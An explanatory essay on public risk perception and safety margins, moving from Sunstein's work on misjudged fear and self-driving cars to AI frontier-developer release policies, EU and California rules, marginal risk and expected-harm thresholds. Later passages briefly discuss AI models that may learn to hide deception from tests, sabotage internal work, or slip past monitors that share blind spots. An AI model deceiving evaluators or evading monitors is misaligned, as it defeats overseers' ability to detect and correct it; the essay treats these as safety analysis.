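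The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this gives the public too much credit. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency in the late 1980s. The public ranked radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites among its greatest health worries, but the agency's experts rated none of them a high risk. The experts did give a high rating to indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, which the public put near the bottom. The agency noted with concern that its spending seemed to follow the public's list.

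Sunstein also questions the evidence for a richer rationality. The researchers chose the qualities and asked people to rate hazards on them, so people may have called a hazard dreadful or uncontrollable because they already thought it dangerous. In one list of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th, although the two hardly differ in how voluntary or fair they are. People put pesticides seventh and X-rays 30th. He suspects that many people get the numbers wrong because they judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. Americans overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes.

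Another part of his explanation is that people often notice the risks of a technology but not its benefits. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although experts considered the danger small. When the work kept schools closed for weeks, many of them changed their minds. The asbestos was as dangerous as before, but the parents could now see the disadvantages of removing it.

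The 1979 estimates count against the simplest version of Sunstein's argument, because people ranked nuclear power first while believing that it killed very few people in a normal year. They do not refute his broader point, since films and news stories may well have inflated people's estimates for a disastrous year, and dread does not justify ignoring radon. It is also hard to say how much extra weight a dreaded risk should get. Starr's data suggested a factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks. Sunstein notes that when the Environmental Protection Agency analysed limits on arsenic, it tried adding 7 percent to the value of the risk reduction because the exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable.

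Sunstein (2006) stresses in *Misfearing* that people fear some hazards too much and others too little. Nuclear power is the usual example of too much fear. Modern reactors have several cooling systems and a containment building, and per unit of electricity they have killed far fewer people than coal. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced the reactors.

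But the public was right to doubt some of the safety margins the industry claimed. Fukushima's owner had prepared the plant for a tsunami about 5.7 metres high, and the one that hit it was more than twice as high. The plant had strong protection against many kinds of failure but far too little against a tsunami that large. The public could not have known this, whether or not they trusted nuclear engineers in general.

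People can also worry too little about a hazard, and this mistake gets less attention because nothing seems to be wrong. Earthquake insurance follows much the same pattern as flood insurance, according to research by Slovic that Sunstein describes. Sales jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade, even though the danger may not have decreased. Drivers on the Morandi Bridge had an even better record to reassure them, since the bridge had stood for decades before it collapsed in 2018.

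Other people's reactions reinforce both mistakes. If neighbours seem frightened, a person with no information of their own may reasonably take that as a sign of danger and become frightened too, adding to the fear that others see. Calm can spread the same way. Sunstein adds that politicians may support laws against dangers they privately consider tiny, because voters would punish them for seeming indifferent.

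*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) replies that culture explains much of this. People with different views of how society should be organized take different dangers seriously, so handing decisions to experts can hide a dispute about values. Kahan and his colleagues want rules that are rational and respect those differences. Sunstein answers that culture works largely through ordinary mental limits, since people with little information copy those around them. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) asks whether the law should respond to popular fears that regulators believe are mistaken.

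Eiser distinguishes between predicting what will happen, which experts should be better at, and deciding what to do about it, which also requires a view of which outcomes matter most. The public has no special insight into whether a weld will hold or how high a wave may be, but it has every right to a say in how much margin to demand against a disaster, who should pay for that margin, and who should bear the remaining risk.

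### How safe a self-driving car must be

People can compare self-driving cars with a familiar danger, human drivers, who kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If cars that were ten times safer replaced all of those drivers, they would still kill about 4,000. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology and society at University College London, interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers between 2019 and 2021. One expected governments to make self-driving cars compulsory eventually, but wasn't sure whether the cars would first need to be ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers. In an earlier survey by other researchers, a sizeable share of the public wanted them to be at least a hundred times safer.

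Such a demand looks irrational if the only aim is to reduce deaths. If society refuses cars that are ten times safer and waits for ones that are a hundred times safer, people will die in crashes that the rejected cars could have prevented. The demand makes more sense if people doubt the safety figure, because someone who suspects that a company's estimate is ten times too optimistic would need a claim of a hundredfold improvement to be confident of a tenfold one. Nobody has shown that people reason this way, and many may just hate the idea of a machine killing someone.

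Stilgoe found two ways of thinking about safety among the people he interviewed. Supporters of the first, which he calls "safety-in-numbers", judge safety by performance, citing miles driven and crashes avoided. The second, "safety-by-design", is more common among engineers who have worked on other dangerous systems. They want to know why the car does what it does, what happens when a sensor or a roadside signal fails, and whether the company has restricted it to roads it can handle. One engineer said that safety assessors should start by assuming the car will kill someone and then look for everything wrong with it.

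The second group is asking about margins, although Stilgoe does not use the term this way. Backup systems and limits on where the car may drive help determine what happens when conditions get worse, and a record of safe miles may not show this. A regulator still needs that record, because a well-designed car can perform badly.

Stilgoe also helped run discussions with 150 members of the British public in 2018 and 2019. The participants knew that human drivers are dangerous, and many hoped driverless cars would help disabled people. But they also asked who would benefit, who would be responsible for a crash, and whether women would be safe sharing a driverless ride at night. One accepted that engineers would learn from accidents but didn't want his or her own family to be in them. Another was sure that nobody would allow such a car on the road until someone had proved it safe.

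That second participant was trusting an inspection that might not have happened. The assumption is natural, because ordinary cars must pass tests before anyone can sell them. But according to Stilgoe, there were few clear rules at the time for testing or approving self-driving cars, and regulators relied heavily on the companies' own safety arguments. He concludes that "safe enough" also depends on what the cars are for and who is supposed to benefit from them, and that the public should help decide how developers test them. He is right about who should set the standard, but public discussion cannot show whether a particular car meets it.

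Most people have never ridden in a self-driving car. The American Automobile Association found in early 2025 that 13 percent of US drivers would trust one to carry them, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Support was much higher in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars are common. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44 percent of the city's voters supported driverless taxis in September 2023 and 67 percent did in July 2025. Voters may have been responding to Waymo's good safety record or just getting used to the cars, but the polls don't show which.

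### Worrying about AI while using it

AI is harder to judge than a car, because its users cannot inspect it and they disagree about what would count as an AI disaster. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent said AI systems should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) contrasts this standard with expert forecasts that put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying.

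Noetel doesn't show how he calculated the factor of 4,000, but it appears to compare expected deaths per year. Airline crashes kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly the five full Boeing 787s a day that Noetel describes. Forecasts from a 2022 tournament give a figure close to his. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and a 2.13 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity.

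In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.75 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity adds about 14 million. Together, spread over 78 years, these come to about 570,000 deaths a year, or 3,800 times the airline figure. The tournament's AI experts gave higher chances, which produce a ratio close to the 30,000 that Noetel also mentions.

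The airline figure is a count of people who died, while the AI figure is an average over possible futures, most of which involve no such catastrophe. Comparing the AI risk to five airliner crashes a day is therefore misleading, because a society would notice those crashes at once and could ground the remaining planes. If the forecasts are ten times too high, the ratio falls to about 400, still far above the standard Australians say they want.

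The demand for aviation-level safety may not be very precise. *Risk Within Reason* reports that people find it very hard to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one 100 times larger. Someone who asks for aviation-level safety probably means "extremely safe" and is unlikely to tell a pollster that a lower standard is fine. Other answers in the survey show more clearly what people would give up. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

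Only 23 percent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74 percent worried more about too little regulation than too much. British attitudes are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. People who cannot inspect a system apparently want someone other than the company selling it to do so.

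In the British survey, opinions varied widely across eight uses of AI. Driverless cars were the least popular, although 63 percent of people saw better access to transport as a major benefit. People were more positive about AI that looks for cancer in scans, but 64 percent worried that doctors would rely on it too much. Concern about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits rose from 44 to 59 percent in two years. Only 18 percent had heard of this use, compared with 93 percent for driverless cars, so most people had never had a reason to consider whether it was safe.

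AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is, but they worry about many of the same things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers and compares it with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

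When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named a threat to humanity's existence. They take this as evidence that such threats receive too much attention. But the question did not measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who expects AI to spread lies every day and gives extinction a 5 percent chance might well answer "misinformation". Fewer than one in ten of the researchers they invited completed the survey, and AI has changed a great deal since 2024.

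A larger 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Sixty-six percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Use grew quickly over the same years. By late 2024, 40 percent of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

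In their review of this research, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that people's thoughts about AI, their feelings about it and their behavior can all differ. Poll results also depend heavily on the wording of the questions. People who keep using a technology they say they fear may still be sincere about that fear.

That conclusion would repeat Starr's mistake of treating behaviour as consent. A person who fears flying can avoid a plane crash by staying on the ground, but a person who fears that AI will help someone make a biological weapon gets no protection from giving up a chatbot that drafts emails. Using the chatbot is voluntary and mostly carries small personal risks, such as a wrong answer or a leaked secret, whereas everyone would share the risk of a catastrophe, including people who have never used AI.

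## The margins written into rules for releasing AI models

People who cannot inspect an AI model depend on the rules its developer follows when deciding whether to release it. Since 2023 the leading developers have published such rules, which they wrote themselves and can change. But outside reviewers and a few governments have begun to check whether the developers follow them.

Most of these rules use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches that level, the developer might protect the model's files better against theft and add filters that block dangerous answers. The threshold is like the maximum load a bridge can bear, where the model's ability is the load and the existing safeguards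 are the bridge.

A developer can leave a margin at several points. It can set its tests to trigger a warning while the model is still well below the threshold. It can repeat the tests often enough that a model cannot improve too much between them. It can also build safeguards that would stop attackers more skilled than those it expects to face.

A test measures only what the testers got a model to do, and someone with better prompts or a little extra training may get it to do more later. A model's ability therefore can't be measured as directly as a train's weight.

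### A sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

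Anthropic (2023) measured the distance to the next level in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with older methods. Effective compute therefore rises with better methods as well as with more computers. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It planned to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

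Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 units passes. When Anthropic tests it again at 396, the tests trigger and training stops, with the model about a third below the danger point. That leaves a factor of 600 ÷ 396, or about 1.5, to cover mistakes in the tests. If the tests actually triggered at 160 units instead of 100, a model could pass at 159 and reach 636 before anyone tested it again.

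The buffer also provided time. Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of the world's best model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes six months. If progress became twice as fast, the buffer would last only three months.

### From a number to a burden of proof

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review of its first year under the policy, it also reported that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, had finished one round of tests three days late, and had omitted from some tests basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but outsiders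 would have had little chance of discovering on their own that part of the buffer was missing.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on a burden of proof instead. Staff had to assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Unless they could then show that the model was "sufficiently" below each threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The board that investigated the Columbia accident had likewise wanted NASA's managers to demand proof that the shuttle was safe.

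Anthropic also told its testers to allow for the possibility that a model might be stolen or that customers might train it further, and to test versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise in effective compute until stronger safeguards were in place.

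The longer interval between tests reduced the margin. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training were equivalent to a threefold rise in effective compute each year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. A model's effective compute could therefore rise by almost 4 × 1.7, or nearly sevenfold, before a full assessment was due, compared with about 5.3-fold under the three-month schedule. The sevenfold rise was more than the old buffer. Anthropic expected the extra time to produce better tests, and it required staff to forecast how much a model might improve before the next round.

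Because of the burden of proof, Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them.

### When tests cannot settle the matter

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It explained that several models had come close to thresholds, but no one could say whether they had crossed them, and it called this a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the models helped people, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

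Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards when in doubt. Anthropic could do that at level 3, but it expected the safeguards for later levels to be far harder to build. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, described protecting a model against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that its findings would persuade governments and competitors to act, but that had mostly not happened.

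Version 3.0 therefore separated two lists. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not promise to do alone. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected the retreat from hard commitments to upset some people. He added that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

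| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests every fourfold rise or three months | Full assessment after a fourfold rise or six months of improvements | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much stronger models |
| Distance from the threshold | About sixfold | "Sufficiently" below | No set distance; a case about overall risk |
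| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training | Use interim measures, or withdraw the model | Delay required only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic issued five versions of its release rules between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, for example by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand an external review. Anthropic logged every change publicly, whereas organizations that normalize deviance come to accept departures from their standards without noticing. Even so, a threshold is a weaker limit if the company can redefine it as its models approach it.

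### A threshold met by expectation

One redefinition that soon mattered was of the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets two conditions, either of which meets the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year, for example, they would have to grow 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not apply if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because it wanted the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself.

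Version 2.2 set its first threshold for automated research much lower, at the ability to do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher. It required developers of a model that reached this threshold to argue that the model would not pursue dangerous goals of its own. Version 3.4 addresses most of that concern under a separate threshold, for models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work.

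METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data when it examined Anthropic's evidence about the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it, but a gap of 1.5 percent is much smaller than the likely error in any measurement of AI progress.

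On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models had done. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had noticed a previous speed-up only after it happened. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements arrive late, but the public cannot check this one because Anthropic withheld some of the evidence to avoid helping other developers.

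Reaching the threshold does not automatically stop work. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, study its models' behaviour more thoroughly and pursue better security. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information, an outside expert must review the full version. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it must delay the model. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In other situations, delaying is optional.

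IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on an earlier version of the filing, says that Anthropic was considering another revision to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company can evidently restore some margin without being required to, though it can also end such a delay whenever it likes.

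### Safeguards and the attackers they must stop

A margin in the safeguards is useful even if nobody knows exactly how capable a model is. Developers measure this margin by paying people to attack the safeguards. Anthropic offers rewards to outsiders who find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding such weaknesses that is at least as good as all those outsiders combined.

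Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. It had compared the system's findings with those of outsiders between April and September. Finding more holes than the outsiders lets the company close them before a similar attacker can use them. The result is weaker evidence that Anthropic could stop a government with a large team of experts, which it says it may eventually need to do.

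### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, sets two thresholds for each type of danger. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could open up new routes, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has no numerical buffer, but OpenAI can apply safeguards early. It did so in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definite evidence that the model had reached that level.

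Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a stated buffer. Its tests have an "alert threshold" that a model should trigger if it might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In later versions, including the third, from September 2025, it promises regular testing without those figures. Two companies chose numbers early on and then dropped them, although the numbers had at least let outsiders ask whether each company was keeping to them.

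### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the safety duties in the AI Act. Measure 4.1 requires companies that sign the code to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss what a model can do, and people who get around the safeguards.

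Measure 7.2 requires companies to explain to regulators why they went ahead, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and to describe what would invalidate their reasoning. The Code requires margins to be "appropriate" but does not specify their size, much like a building code that requires a factor of safety and lets each builder choose it. But an official who sees reports from several companies can compare their choices, which the public cannot do.

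OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to every company that sells such models in the EU. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties for only a few months, since August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking the rules it wrote for itself, but not for writing rules with little safety margin.

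Even a written rule can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

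### Marginal risk

Developers may judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, rather than by its total risk. Their conclusion can depend on which baseline they choose. Suppose an amateur has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous weapon with a search engine, a 5 in 1,000 chance with the best model already on sale, and a 6 in 1,000 chance with a new model. Success is six times as likely with the new model as with the search engine, but only 20% more likely than with the existing model.

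Anthropic has changed the baseline against which it judges the risk its models add. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' language models in that baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2025 it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, because its own model would then add little risk. The 2026 policy sets conditions for such reasoning. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if this added, or marginal, risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, and Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. OpenAI has reserved a similar right to adjust its safeguards, but promises to announce any change and to stay more protective than the developer that prompted it.

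The argument for marginal risk is that it describes what a single company can change. If dangerous help is already available elsewhere, withholding one more source protects hardly anyone and denies users its benefits. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop and others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models.

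Developers who each consider only the risk their own model adds can still produce a large risk together. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help an amateur make a weapon, and none of the models has safeguards. The chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year if any model lacks safeguards, and 0.1 percent if none does. Each developer correctly calculates that adding safeguards to its own model alone would not lower the risk, because an attacker would use one of the other nine. The marginal risks of the ten models therefore add up to zero, even though adding safeguards to all of them would cut the chance of an attack by 90 percent.

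Some dangers do add up across developers, such as a model sabotaging work inside the company that built it. If each of ten developers runs a 0.1 percent yearly risk of such a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 percent a year. If each new generation of models then adds another 0.1 percentage points per developer, and each company compares its new model only with its last one, each developer runs a 0.5 percent risk by the fifth generation. The total is then about 4.9 percent, although no single release added more than 0.1 points.

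Fixing the date of the baseline prevents this drift. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's 2025 policy compared a model's help with what people could find online in 2023, and OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date does not help when each of ten developers is waiting for the other nine to act. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone. Its promise to match competitors with strong safeguards partly addresses this, and would work better if the others made the same promise and everyone could check. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies.

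### Thresholds derived from expected harm

A common threshold would stop developers from using one another's standards as an excuse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels at which they would consider a risk intolerable, but each chose its own. Some researchers have proposed basing thresholds on the amount of harm society would accept, as regulators do for dams and chemical plants.

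Suppose a society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. For a disaster that kills a million, the same average allows a chance of only 1 in 10 million. If ten developers share the first limit equally, each may add a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. If 20 groups a year would try to misuse a particular developer's model, each attempt must have less than a 1 in 2 million chance of succeeding. The developer would set its threshold at the level of model ability that pushes the chance above that limit.

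Every step after the first depends on a guess. If 200 groups would try instead of 20, each attempt would have to be ten times less likely to succeed to keep the total risk the same, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many would try. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommended in 2024 that companies use risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test.

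IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, suggested numerical limits on risk. A company would choose a yearly limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion for Anthropic's level 4, then set the level 3 limit a hundred times lower. Under the most lenient choice, a model would need level 3 safeguards once its yearly risk exceeded 1 in a million. The range spans a factor of a million, so two companies could both follow the advice and still have very different standards.

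These limits apply to a model's risk before its developer adds safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers build and test their models, so AI has no fixed probability of causing one. That is a good reason to estimate the risk again after adding safeguards, but a limit is still needed. A regulator could divide one limit among all ten developers, whereas a company that sets its own cannot make the other nine keep to their share.

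## Whether AI is being deployed without a margin

The companies' rules limit how close a model may come to a dangerous ability. They don't establish how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or how badly people could misjudge that chance before the harm became permanent. Some critics say developers are taking an enormous risk without a safety margin. Others reply that slow adoption, overlapping defences and the ability to repair damage already provide one, though nobody has measured it.

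### What a refinery would accept

A former ExxonMobil engineer compares AI with other dangerous industries in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superhuman AI, but the engineer writes in a personal capacity.

The engineer roughly estimates that well-run American refineries routinely limit each hazard to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, and the astronauts know this when they volunteer. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

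The engineer concedes that these numbers measure different things. The AI figure covers a whole field over many years, while the refinery figure covers one hazard for one year. The comparison also leaves out whatever good AI might do. Spreading the AI figure of 5 percent over 50 years gives about 1 in 1,000 a year. If ten developers contribute equally, each is responsible for about 1 in 10,000 a year. That matches the refinery's limit, but that limit is for one death, and the AI figure is for a disaster that could kill 8 billion people.

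The engineer adds that the risk would still be extraordinary even if the estimate were a few orders of magnitude too high. A thousandth of 5 percent is 1 in 20,000, about 17 times the limit Compton is supposed to have set on the chance of igniting the atmosphere.

The missing benefits are a more serious gap. A society might accept a higher risk from a technology that cured major diseases, as NASA accepts a higher risk to reach orbit. But astronauts accept that risk for themselves. And half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for very large benefits.

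The engineer also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, a point that bears more directly on margins because it doesn't depend on a survey. A driver notices a flat tyre on a moving car and fixes it, but discovers a flat spare only in an emergency. Developers look for evident failures in AI by giving a model chances to cheat or deceive. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may become honest, or it may only get better at hiding deception. The test results could look the same either way, so the developer could no longer rely on them as a warning.

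### Whether a margin needs a theory

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, doubts that anyone could design a proper margin for advanced AI today. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he describes how colleagues at his former firm built devices that had to work the first time, such as a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the device should do and the conditions it would face. They had a theory that predicted its performance from its parts, and they checked whether measurements matched the theory, not just whether the device passed its tests. They also used the theory to identify where they needed spare strength or a backup.

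Byrnes argues that none of this is available for an AI that could found and run a company by itself. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 that covered cloud computing, because the business did not yet exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of. Byrnes still wants to use the engineers' methods, perhaps applying them to an AI's motives instead of its actions, but admits he doesn't know how to do so. He thinks the methods are essential because AIs that can spread around the world and entrench their power will have to behave well the first time.

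The history of building suggests that Byrnes overstates the need for a theory. Masons built safe walls by proportion for centuries, and drivers keep a three-second gap without calculating anything. But people found those rules by trial and error, which works only if someone survives the failures and can learn from them. His argument therefore rests mainly on his claim that some AI failures will allow no second attempt.

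Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough for AI, and that rejecting them was "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had made. A year later Achiam asked for hundreds of pages of documentation on how AI should behave in each use and how much error is acceptable. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that companies already write long specifications of this kind for their chatbots.

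Another commenter suggests that the law is a specification too, since it tells a human founder what not to do. Byrnes replies that a clever AI will find loopholes in the letter of any list, and that if it can reliably follow the spirit of a list, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. He is right that a list cannot make an AI want to obey it. But a detailed list, unlike "don't do bad things", helps people and other machines notice violations.

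Reliability in a narrow task, which some readers would accept, may not hold when conditions change. Byrnes compares a model that resists a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time to a car that works 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail at once in cold rain. Even under the original conditions, a million attempts a day would produce 100 failures, which is tolerable if each failure is small and someone can repair it.

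Others argue that redundancy could provide a margin, because a data centre would run many AIs and engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 1 dangerous act in 10. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. But if they share a blind spot that covers 1 dangerous act in 20, all three will miss at least 1 in 20, which is 50 times more than designers who assumed independence would expect. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots.

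### Margins outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, look for safety in how people adopt a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report on about 50 kinds of systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as insurance pricing. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistical methods. A major reason was safety, because complicated models are hard to test for every condition in which they will be used. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In the tests, the tool had used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice would be known too late to help.

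Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to require AI to work reliably on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything important.

They also expect market pressure to help, and cite self-driving cars, where Waymo has prospered while Uber and Cruise, which had worse safety records, gave up. They admit that this pressure has worked less well on social media, where it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. A catastrophic failure would differ from both cases, because the market can punish a company only after the harm is done.

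The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's margin comes from what Wildavsky called resilience. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and screening orders for dangerous materials hinders anyone trying to poison people. They prefer such defences to limits on who may have powerful AI, because those limits fail everywhere at once if someone leaks a model.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument from slow adoption does not cover criminals, who can try a new tool without institutional approval. They add that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Some of the safety margin that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on has therefore been proposed but does not yet exist.

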